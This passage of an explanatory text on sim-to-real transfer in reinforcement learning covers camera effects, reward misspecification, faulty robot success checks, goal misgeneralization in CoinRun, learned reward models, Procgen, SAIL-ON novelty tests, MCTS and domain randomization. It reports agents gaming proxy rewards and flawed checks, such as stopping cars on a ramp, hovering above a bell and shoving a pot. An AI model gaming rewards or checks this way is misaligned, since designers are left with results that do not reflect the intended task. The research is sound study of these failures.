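|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.3 days |
| Camera system | 0.006 | 0.65 | 8.2 days |
| Full system | 0.021 | 0.49 | 19.1 days |

The simulation-trained agent went from far above human level to roughly random play. The camera alone caused this, since the rules and timing of the game had not changed. Its image was somewhat darker and blurrier than the original, with slight distortion and different colours, none of which would stop a person from playing. Nearly all of the sim-to-real loss therefore came from observation rather than transitions. Because the score was already close to zero with the camera, the benchmark cannot measure how much the delay and real-time play would have lowered this agent's score on their own.

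Of the agents trained on the two physical systems, the one that had to play in real time scored 0.49, compared with 0.65 for the one whose game waited for it. This difference only roughly indicates how much real-time play lowers the score, because with one trained agent per system, part of it could be due to chance in training.

Both scores are well above random play, so DQN can learn under these conditions. But when Zhou and colleagues moved the cropped camera image up by five pixels, both agents' scores fell to about 0.02, because training on the real system had fitted each policy to one exact camera position.

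## When the rewards, rules or goals are poorly specified

An agent can fail after deployment even if the simulator's physics and cameras are accurate. The simulator may reward the wrong behaviour, leave out a variable that matters, or include only situations in which two different goals earn the same reward.

### Rewards that leave out part of the task

Designers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward a stand-in, or proxy. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between this proxy and the true objective. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early controlled study of this problem. They used simulators of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid, and wrote nine proxy rewards, each differing from a stated true reward in a known way. Some gave part of the objective the wrong weight, some measured the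 wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road. They trained policies of different sizes on the proxies and scored each policy on both its proxy and the true reward.

In one task, the policy controls self-driving cars joining a highway. The true objective is mainly a short average commute, but the proxy reward is based on high average speed. Smaller policies merged their cars into the other traffic, slowing it slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to slow down.

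Suppose ten cars each have 3 kilometres to drive. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second and take 120 seconds. If it waits on the ramp for ten minutes, the other nine travel at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. While it waits, the average speed is 27 metres per second, up from 25, but the average commute rises from 120 seconds to at least 150.

With five of the nine proxies, larger policies did worse on the true reward, though they typically scored higher on the proxy. In four of these cases, the drop in true reward was sudden. With the other four proxies, larger policies did not do worse on the true reward. In one of these, a Riverraid task, longer training did cause a drop, after both rewards had risen at first. In another version of Riverraid, which rewarded survival without shooting, larger policies also scored more points in the actual game.

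Some of these failures depend on what counts as the true objective. In the insulin task, larger policies reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which was the proxy, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment, though a patient with good insurance might care more about the lower risk than the cost.

The failures were also hard to detect. In all but one of the traffic tasks, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation would have found little wrong. Pan and colleagues tried to flag bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of their detectors did little better than chance on at least one task.

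### Simulated successes that would fail on a real robot

Success checks, the short programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task, can also leave out part of the task. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the checks for 142 tasks in three robot benchmarks. A language model compared each task's instruction with the code of its check, then built simulated situations in which the check might not match the instruction. After reviewing images of these situations, the researchers counted 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty of the defects made the check accept a run that did not complete the task, and 21 made it reject a run that did.

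One success check counted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper was still holding it 21 centimetres above. It tested the mouse's horizontal position and whether the gripper had received a command to open, but not the mouse's height or whether the fingers had let go. In another task, the robot had to click a bell, and a policy called X-VLA often stopped with its gripper just above the bell. Its success rate was 95% with the original check and 20% with a repaired check that required contact. A real bell would not have rung in most of those runs, however accurate the simulated physics.

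Such errors can survive because developers tend to test checks on expert demonstrations, which complete the task properly. The errors affected overall results less than the bell example suggests. Repairing the checks changed at most 9.1% of any policy's results and left the rankings the same. In the RoboDojo benchmark, the original checks had made policies look worse than they were.

Reinforcement learning can make a policy exploit a faulty check more often. In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to lift a can and place it beside a pot. The check looked only at where the can and pot ended up, so pushing the pot to the can also counted as a success. With the RL-ZVP training method, the rate of this pushing ranged from 0.6% to 20% across five runs that differed only in random seed. A designer who examined only one run could easily have missed the problem.

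On a real robot, the RL-ZVP policy shoved the pot in 5 of 25 trials and placed the can properly in only 2. Unrealistic contact forces had made the simulated pot move much more than the real one, so a shove that counted as a success in simulation often failed on the real robot. But even with perfect physics, the robot would have moved the pot instead of lifting the can.

### When the state leaves out a variable

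Suppose the warehouse robot can take a corner fast or slowly. Its simulator contains only stable bins, but 20% of the real bins are top-heavy and tip over in a fast turn. The two kinds look the same to the robot's camera. The table gives the return for each choice.

| Corner | Stable bin | Top-heavy bin | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Slow | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the simulator, the robot learns to corner fast and scores 10. In the warehouse, cornering fast scores 10 with 80% of the bins but −40 with the 20% that are top-heavy. The robot therefore averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, a sim-to-real gap of 10. Cornering fast is the better choice only if fewer than 4% of the bins are top-heavy.

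If the engineer adds top-heavy bins to the simulator in the right proportion, the robot learns to take every corner slowly and averages 8. It cannot do better while its observations are the same for both kinds of bin, because the best cornering speed depends on which one it is carrying. A sensor that distinguishes the bins would raise the average to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. A policy with memory might achieve some of this improvement without a new sensor by using how much the bin swayed when the robot lifted it, but only if the simulator models the sway.

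The opposite mistake is to give the policy information in training that it won't have later. Liu and colleagues note that simulators may provide the full state when real observations are partial or delayed. If the simulator labels every top-heavy bin, the robot learns to slow down only for those bins and scores 9.6 in simulation. But if the real software lacks this label and treats every bin as stable, the robot corners fast every time and averages 0 again.

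### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Even when the reward and the state are both right, training may not determine which goal the agent learns. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin.

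The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels and became good at reaching the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random places in the test levels. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

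When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The critic, the network that predicts the return, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and its predictions hardly changed when the coin was missing. The agent's policy and its critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

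Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. But a little variation isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the location as a guide until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

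*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why the share of varied levels matters. Suppose each level's return lies between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour in only 1% of levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so it may produce this agent.

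They tested this with a simulated mouse in three grid-world tasks. With ordinary training, which drew levels at random, the agent learned the wrong goal in two tasks unless at least about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third task, 1% was enough. They also tried training that favours levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent with the wrong goal does badly in the levels that distinguish the two goals, so it gets more practice on them. In the task with cheese in a corner, agents trained this way learned the right goal with only 1% of these levels.

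Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralization, but the proof assumes that the simulator can produce the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. In practice, the program also has to estimate the best possible return. In a task with keys and chests, one regret-based method estimated it badly and did worse than random sampling.

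Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether such mistaken goals can be predicted. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on two goals in succession, and then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 new environments. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. In 89.7% of cases, scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favour in the others. The first goal also continued to influence agents after they had trained on the second.

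Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. But Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A designer therefore can't assume that all agents will favour the same features, though Brown and Young could partly predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Both experiments used simple mazes, so it is unclear how well such predictions would work for a robot.

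### Why more training in the same simulator doesn't help

Suppose one designer wants the agent to collect the coin and another wants it to reach the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, both can use the same simulator with the same rewards. The learning algorithm then receives the same data in both cases, so it has no basis for learning different goals. More episodes would not help, because they would be the same too. The same applies to the warehouse simulator, which produces identical runs whether 0% or 20% of the real bins are top-heavy.

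Deeper search has the same limitation. Tree search would choose the fast corner with more confidence and could find the pot-shoving shortcut sooner. Adaptive stress testing finds only what the simulator counts as a failure. If a gripper stops above the bell and the check records a success, the adversary earns no reward for finding that run. KataGo's early passing was different because the simulator scored those games correctly, so an adversary could learn from KataGo's losses.

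People can still use the simulator to find some specification errors if they have other information about the task. Song and colleagues found all 61 defects by running the original checks in unmodified simulators, but they needed the written instructions to recognise them. Anyone who knows what the robot is supposed to do can see from a video that it shoved the pot. In CoinRun, the designer only has to move the coin to reveal the error. The missing variable is harder to find because no simulated run contains a top-heavy bin. Someone has to think of it or see one tip over in the warehouse.

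### Do better specifications, human feedback or learned rewards solve the problem?

Better specifications fix errors that someone has identified. The checks that Song and colleagues repaired rejected the false successes the team had found and still accepted 1,233 expert demonstrations. Deng and colleagues added a bonus of up to 0.2 points for avoiding hard contact with objects the robot was not supposed to handle. This cut the rate of pot-shoving to between 0.6% and 1.3% in simulation, and the robot did not shove the pot in any of 25 real trials. In CoinRun, the reward was already correct, so the training levels had to change instead.

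Human feedback can catch errors that nobody wrote a check for. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe human judgement as the closest to the intended task. It is expensive, so developers often train a model on a limited number of human judgements and use that instead, but the model may be wrong in situations unlike its training data. Human feedback also depends on which situations people see. Someone who watched only CoinRun's training levels would see the agent reach the coin nearly every time and would have no reason to object.

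Human ratings can also reward something irrelevant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable a result really is, s is an irrelevant feature that people tended to favour, and α is the weight on q. Suppose s is how smooth a delivery looks on video, and α is 0.6, which leaves a weight of 0.4 on s. A careful but jerky delivery with q = 0.9 and s = 0.3 gets a reward of 0.66. A smooth one with q = 0.7 and s = 0.9 gets 0.78, so training favours it even though it is less acceptable. In the paper's own example, training on human preferences lowers the true acceptance rate, although the reward had seemed to predict acceptance well.

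In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested learned rewards by training a robot policy to open the middle of several drawers. They used a reward model called Robometer, which scores a run from camera images and a written instruction. The table shows how this training changed the simulated results, in percentage points, compared with training on the simulator's measure of task completion.

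| Reward | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, the Robometer training appeared to work. The reward model also passed the usual accuracy test: given one success and one failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved little, and these were easy to tell from successes. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

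Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Training makes runs with above-average scores more common, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures increased, while other runs became less common. The effect carried over to a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. When the simulator's own measure was used as the reward instead, wrong-drawer failures were 10% of trials after training.

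Luo and colleagues show that developers can check for this problem before training. Developers run the initial policy, label the results, and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the runs those failures could replace. The check correctly predicted whether these failures would increase in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. It took at most 512 runs of the policy, while training once took 5,040.

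They also found a repair, which puts every object not named in the instruction back where it started after each simulated run, then renders the images again for the reward model. The robot then gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. On the real robot, wrong-drawer failures fell to 10.8%, while the success rate stayed about the same. But both the check and the repair require someone to have anticipated this kind of failure, and the repair also needs a simulator that can put the objects back.

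## When the environment changes in ways the simulator never contained

Designers can't anticipate every failure, but they can train an agent on a wide range of situations and hope that it copes with the rest. Whether it does depends on what changes. A shelf layout can be new to the warehouse robot but still within the range that the simulator could generate, whereas another firm's robots are truly new because the simulator doesn't contain them.

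### New levels of a familiar game

Procgen is the standard test of how agents perform on unfamiliar levels. It is a set of 16 video games, including CoinRun, in which a program generates each level's layout, artwork and objects. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game for 200 million steps. They then measured the generalization gap, the average return on the training levels minus the average return on unseen ones.

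With small training sets, the gap was large in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close it. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised the score on the training levels themselves, probably because skills learned on some levels helped on others. When the researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order, most became competent at the first several levels. But randomizing the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

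These results are now dated, but the number of levels still matters. How many are needed depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, while Procgen required more than 10,000.

A small gap can also mean that the agent fails everywhere. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compared trained agents with random play. The agents trained on 200 levels and took a further test on 100 unseen ones. In the game Heist, which pays 10 points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise, the average scores were:

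| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 |
| Trained for 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 |
| Trained for 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 |

The agent from the longer run scored nearly twice as high as random play on the training levels but no better than random play on new ones. That run also used more parallel copies of the game, which may partly explain the higher training score. In Fruitbot, however, an agent trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps averaged 22.9 on unseen levels, compared with −2.7 for random play.

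*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Heist and Maze as the hardest Procgen games to generalize in, and made progress on both by changing the demonstrations that a policy learns to imitate. Ordinary imitation overfitted to the 200 training levels. Policies that imitated experts who couldn't see part of the task information did about as well as ordinary imitation on those levels and kept improving on unseen ones.

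More training helps less when the environment changes. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) split the loss between training and deployment into a part due to imperfect generalization and a part due to changes in the environment, and proved a bound on each. More training episodes lower the first bound but not the second, which depends on how much the starting conditions and transition probabilities have changed. The transition term grows with the square of the episode's length, much as in the simulation lemma.

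### Novelty without warning in SAIL-ON

The largest test of how AI systems handle true novelty was SAIL-ON, a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2019) argued in its announcement that systems able to master chess and Go still adapted poorly to surprise moves by an adversary, changing weather or unfamiliar terrain. The program ran until 2023, with ten teams designing agents and six designing tests. Holder and colleagues explain that DARPA kept the two groups separate because researchers had often invented the novelties used to test their own agents. The test domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, Cart Pole and a version of Doom, as well as image recognition.

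The novelties came in eight types, from new objects to new goals. In chess, for example, captured pieces might return to the board after a delay. Each trial was a series of games that began under the ordinary rules, and at some point the evaluators introduced a novelty without telling the agent. A baseline agent that could not adapt played the same series.

A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent reported a novelty after it appeared and never before. This standard is demanding because an agent that raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary games would fail about 40% of the trials in which the novelty appears after 50 games. The evaluators also counted how many games the agent needed to detect the novelty.

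They scored recovery in two ways, where P is a measure of performance such as the share of games won:

- Novelty reaction performance = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before)
- Performance task improvement = P(agent, after) / [P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after)]

Suppose the baseline wins 60% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent wins 45% after it. The agent's reaction performance is 0.75, which means it does worse than the baseline did before the change. Its task improvement is 0.6, where 0.5 would mean it matched the baseline after the change. The evaluators calculated both scores separately for the first 10% of games after the change, to see how quickly agents recovered.

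*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the Monopoly agent that did best on most measures in one evaluation, where each trial had 100 games against three baseline players. Its designers avoided Monte Carlo tree search because dice, cards and other players' decisions create too many branches. They also avoided a pre-trained network because they didn't know what would change. Their agent looked one step ahead and valued each resulting position with a formula that used current values for things such as rents and dice probabilities. When the agent observed that one of these values had changed, it updated the formula.

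Before any novelty, the agent won 76% of its games, compared with 64% for the next best team's agent. The table shows the results after novelties that the evaluators had rated easy, medium or hard.

| What changed | Trials correctly detected (easy / medium / hard) | Games won (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| New classes of property or action | 40% / 47% / 48% | 71% / 65% / 29% |
| Attributes, such as rents | 90% / 90% / 75% | 70% / 94% / 62% |
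| Representation, such as the order of properties | 52% / 32% / 32% | 75% / 78% / 82% |

The agent coped well with new values for things its formula already contained. With hard new classes, it won only 29% of games, close to the 25% that four equal players would each win, while another team's agent won 43%. With hard changes of representation, the agent correctly detected only 32% of the novelties but won 82% of the games, probably because it was already reading the new positions from the game's state. Holder and colleagues conclude from the whole program that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that identifying the type of novelty did not help agents much either. The evaluators kept the details of the Monopoly changes secret, so it is hard to judge how severe they were.

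### Planning after the dynamics change

A learned policy keeps choosing the actions that worked before the change. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) makes a new plan at every step, so it can adapt as soon as someone corrects its simulator. Until then, it keeps planning for the old environment. In *Act as You Learn*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in Cliff Walking, a grid world where the agent has to cross slippery ground without falling off a cliff. They lowered the chance of moving in the intended direction from 70% to 40%. MCTS then had an average return of 0.63 with the correct new model and −0.52 with an estimate of the old one.

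AlphaZero-style search can fail even with a correct simulator if the network guiding it is out of date. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained agents to cross a small maze with two walls, one with a gap on the left and one with a gap on the right. They then swapped the sides. The search used the new map, but the network still gave high values to squares near the old gaps, so the search kept selecting moves into a solid wall. Bumping into the wall carried no penalty and left the agent where it was. Each bump lowered the estimated value only through the discount factor of 0.95, so halving the estimate took about 14 bumps in a row.

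Larger search budgets barely helped, but a combination of three changes worked: searching greedily, so that the tree grew deeper; keeping the useful part of the tree after each move; and cutting off any branch that returned to a square already on its path. Without the third change, the agent almost never reached the goal. The mazes had no randomness, and loops are harder to identify in continuous environments.

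Policy-augmented MCTS keeps the old knowledge outside the tree, where it can't misdirect the search. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, describe the procedure:

1. Before the change, train a network to estimate Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s.
2. After the change, update the simulator and run ordinary MCTS in it from the current state. This gives a second estimate, G(s,a).
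3. Choose the action with the highest αQ(s,a) + (1 − α)G(s,a), where α is between 0 and 1.
4. To set α, try several values in the updated simulator with short searches, and keep the one with the best return.

Suppose the old network values turning left at 10 and right at 8, while the search gives 4 and 9. With α = 0.5, the combined scores are 7 and 8.5, so the agent turns right. With α = 0.9, they are 9.4 and 8.1, so it turns left.

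The method is guaranteed to pick the best action if αε + (1 − α)δ ≤ ψ/2. Here ε is the largest error in the old values, δ is the largest error in the search's estimates, and ψ is the true difference in value between the best action and the second best. Nobody knows ψ in the changed environment, so Pettet and colleagues replace it with a figure calculated from the old environment, but they use an upper bound where the argument needs a lower bound. Taken literally, their version guarantees that the old values alone (α = 1) always pick the best action, which their own experiments contradict.

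In those experiments, a policy was trained on Cart Pole under normal gravity, which was then increased. The table shows average scores out of a possible 2,500.

| Gravity (m/s²) | Old policy | MCTS | AlphaZero | Policy-augmented MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 (original) | 2,500 | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 918 | 2,279 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |

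At a gravity of 50, the old policy was useless by itself, but using its values in the search raised the score from 779 to perfect. In Cliff Walking, however, the combined method scored exactly the same as MCTS after every change, and in Lunar Lander it scored the same as the old policy, so in these environments it only matched the better of the two. AlphaZero beat the combined method after two of the changes in mass on Cart Pole.

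The method's appeal is its speed. Choosing α took about 80 seconds, while updating the old policy took 7 minutes and updating AlphaZero's network took almost 9 hours. But the method requires a simulator that someone has already corrected, at least approximately.

Luo and colleagues' adaptive MCTS requires knowing only that something has changed. It learns the new dynamics as it acts, using a network that also estimates its own uncertainty. Where this uncertainty is high, the search treats each action as leading to the worst possible next state, and otherwise it uses the learned probabilities. On the more slippery cliff, this method averaged 0.78, better than ordinary MCTS with the correct model, so caution itself must have helped. When the ground was no longer slippery at all, caution was a handicap, and adaptive MCTS averaged 0.69, compared with 0.95 for ordinary MCTS with the outdated model.

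### Does an agent need to recognize that its model is out of date?

Neither method specifies who or what detects the change. *NS-Gym* (2025), a framework for testing agents in changing environments, treats the case where the agent isn't told of a change as a separate problem. One way to detect a change is to compare what the agent's model predicts with what happens. The robot controller in *ARCADE* (2025) keeps updating its model as it runs, and the model's uncertainty rose immediately after each change in dynamics, then fell as it adapted. But the signal can come too late. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt using their recent history, warns that a planner may infer the wrong dynamics from history that predates the change and then plan confidently with them.

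A policy trained broadly enough might not need to detect changes explicitly. The best evidence comes from changes in quantities that the simulator already represents. *DADP* (2026) trained a policy for a simulated walker with friction held constant within each episode, then varied friction during the episode in four ways. The average score, previously 4,100, stayed between 3,772 and 4,348. The policy estimates the dynamics from its latest experience, so it adjusted without explicitly detecting the change.

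The best evidence on the other side comes from language-model agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took tasks that an agent could solve and, without telling the agent, changed something its solution relied on, such as a folder being writable. Every task remained solvable. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, even though the test included only altered tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once. The models had trained on an enormous range of material, yet they often misdiagnosed the change after encountering evidence of it. The weaker ones tended to repeat the failed approach and give up early. Telling the models what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss.

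The same study also offers some support for broad training, which can include practice at diagnosing surprises. Further training on altered tasks improved success on both new altered tasks and ordinary ones, whereas standard training left a significant gap in success between the two.

These experiments don't show that novelty is rare in practice, because they don't measure how often deployed agents meet it. Singh and colleagues chose changes that would break a working strategy, and the walker's designers already had friction in mind as a variable. Broad training is the better-supported approach for variables that designers anticipate. For changes they didn't anticipate, recognizing novelty is most useful when the agent has something safe to do next. In SAIL-ON's military scenario, *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives an agent half marks for detecting the novelty accurately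 and aborting the mission. Similarly, a warehouse robot whose brakes no longer slow it as predicted could stop and call for help without working out whether the cause is oil or a worn brake pad.

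## Methods for making simulated training carry over

A robot that stops and calls for help when its brakes don't work as expected is safe, but it doesn't deliver its bins. Engineers prefer a policy that works in the real environment from the start. To get one, they can correct the simulator with real measurements, train across many versions of the simulator, teach the policy to adapt, plan for the worst case, or finish training on the real robot.

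### Fitting the simulator to real data

System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. The engineer sends commands to the robot and records what happens. An optimizer then finds the parameters e that minimise the sum, over all the recorded steps, of

|x_{t+1} − f(x_t, u_t, e)|²

Here x_t is the real state at step t, u_t is the command, x_{t+1} is the real next state, and f is the simulator's prediction of it. In the lecture notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Liu also describes an active version, in which the engineer chooses commands that make the unknown parameters easier to estimate.

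The method assumes that some set of parameter values reproduces the real system and that the measurements are enough to identify it. Suppose the warehouse robot has a mass of 50 kilograms and a motor force of 100 newtons, so it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. A simulated robot with twice the mass and twice the force accelerates identically, so the two cannot be distinguished by testing the robot empty. With a 50-kilogram load, however, the real robot accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and the simulated one at 1.33. The fitted values can also become inaccurate as the robot wears.

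If no parameter setting fits, engineers can add a learned correction, called a residual model. A neural network learns the difference between the simulator's predictions and the real next states, and the simulator adds this difference to its output. The developers of Swift, the racing drone that beat human champions in 2022, corrected their simulator this way with data from real flights. Liu warns that a correction can overfit a small set of real data or behave badly in conditions the data don't cover.

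Real data are most useful where a policy could exploit the simulator's errors. Dann and colleagues therefore look for the simulator M̂ that minimises

max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where V_π(M) is the value of policy π in the real environment M. In other words, they try to reduce the largest error that any policy could expose. Their program fits a simulator to some initial data and trains a second network, a critic, to estimate where the predictions are worst. It then trains a data-collecting policy to visit those places, adds the new data and repeats the cycle. In one example, an agent has to pass through a gap in a wall where a strong wind blows. Data from random movement rarely covered the gap, so the first simulator got the wind wrong. The next rounds collected data there and corrected it.

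On five control tasks, this method reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in sensitive regions, such as those where a robot's foot hits the ground. On the pendulum task, the error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside learned simulators. Policies trained with their method came close to the best possible return on all four tasks tested, while those trained in simulators fitted the ordinary way failed on three. The ordinary simulators also used different data, collected by a policy that sought reward, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of better fitting.

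The "real" environments in these experiments were simulated. The method used a million steps in each, which would take a robot about five and a half hours at 50 steps per second. During that time the robot would seek out the states that its simulator predicts least accurately, and some of those could damage it.

### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization trains one policy in many versions of a simulator. At the start of each episode, the program draws new parameters ξ, such as friction, mass and delay, from a distribution ν. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

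E_{ξ∼ν}[J(π, ξ)]

which is the average return J over the sampled parameters. This requires no real data, but the designer has to decide which parameters to vary and how widely. OpenAI used large-scale randomization in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn objects in its fingers, and in 2019 to train one to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

A range that is too narrow can exclude the real value, while one that is too wide can make the policy overly cautious. Suppose the warehouse robot has 50 centimetres in which to stop before a doorway and can't sense how slippery the floor is. If the penalty for a collision is much larger than for a slow trip, the policy with the best average return approaches at a speed that is safe on roughly the slipperiest floor in the range. The table shows this speed for three ranges, along with the robot's stopping distance from that speed on a real floor with a friction coefficient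 of 0.6.

| Friction in training | Approach speed | Real stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 2.71 metres per second | 63 cm |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2.21 metres per second | 42 cm |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.99 metres per second | 8 cm |

The first robot runs into the doorway. The third is safe but travels at less than half the speed of the second.

Theory also gives a reason not to add simulators freely. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) defines the sim-to-real gap as the best possible real return minus the policy's real return, so a robot that never leaves its charging dock has a large gap. The paper describes a 2022 result by Chen and colleagues for N candidate simulators that differ enough to be told apart. If episode length is fixed, the policy with the best average return across the simulators has a gap at most proportional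 to N³ log N. Going from 10 candidates to 20 raises this upper bound about tenfold, though the actual gap may grow much more slowly.

Engineers can narrow the range with data they already have from the real system. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that fits a normal distribution over the parameters, with mean μ and covariance Σ, by maximising

Σ log E_ξ[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)]

The sum runs over the recorded transitions, in each of which action a in state s led to state s′. P_ξ is the probability that a simulator with parameters ξ produces that transition. As the amount of data grows, the mean provably converges to the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero.

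The proof assumes that the real system is one of the simulators in the family, that the data can identify it, and that every recorded transition is possible in the simulators. If none of them can produce a recorded transition, that transition has probability zero and its logarithm is undefined, so the engineer can at least tell that something is missing. The theorems concern the fitted range and don't establish how much better a policy trained on it will perform. For that, Fickinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which DROPO, a method of this kind, transferred better than uniform randomization on standard benchmarks.

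Even with a good range of simulated systems, training has to find the policy that performs best on average across it. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) study this problem in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* for linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the command, plus noise. They prove that drawing new systems at every training step leads to the best controller. In their experiments, this also gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing one fixed set of systems. But the proof requires a starting controller that stabilizes every system in the range, and its assumptions limit the range of the numbers that define the system to a width of at most 1/50,000. Practical ranges are far wider, so the proof doesn't cover them.

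### Measure first or randomize?

Time on a real robot is scarce, so engineers need to know how much measuring is worthwhile. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this on a pendulum. A second simulator stood in for reality, with a hidden mass of 2.0 and length of 1.5. Before any measurement, the training simulator assumed 1.0 for both. The researchers varied the number of measurement runs from 0 to 50 and the width of the randomization from zero to 50% either side of the estimate, and trained ten policies for each of the 25 combinations.

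The table shows the average return for some of these settings. Returns in this task are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Measurement runs | Randomization | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −771 |
| 0 | Full plausible range, 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | None | about −420 |
| 10 | None | −344 |
| 50 | None | −337 |

Ten runs gave nearly all the benefit. Whenever the researchers had any measurements, the widest randomization around the estimate lowered the return by 165 to 198 points. Randomizing over the full range was not a substitute for measurement, even though that range contained the true mass and length. Too little training may explain part of this, because a policy that has to handle every plausible pendulum has a harder task to learn.

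Imperfect measurement still helped. After 50 runs, the average error in the estimated parameters had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64 because sensor noise biased the fit. Even so, the policies performed about as well as any in the study. Randomization did help when the researchers had no measurements and the true pendulum was even further from the initial guess.

The experiment favours measurement because the simulator had the right equations and only two unknown numbers. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge this and cite two earlier studies that point the other way. In one, simply applying random forces during training worked about as well as online adaptation when the simulator could not match the real system. Randomization also uses no robot time, so the two methods don't really compete for it. The practical advice is to measure what can be measured, then randomize only over what remains uncertain.

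### Teaching a policy to adapt

A policy trained by plain randomization has to choose one approach speed for every floor if it can't tell them apart. A policy that can work out which floor it is on could go fast on a dry one and slow on a wet one. Liu describes a common way to train such a policy in two stages:

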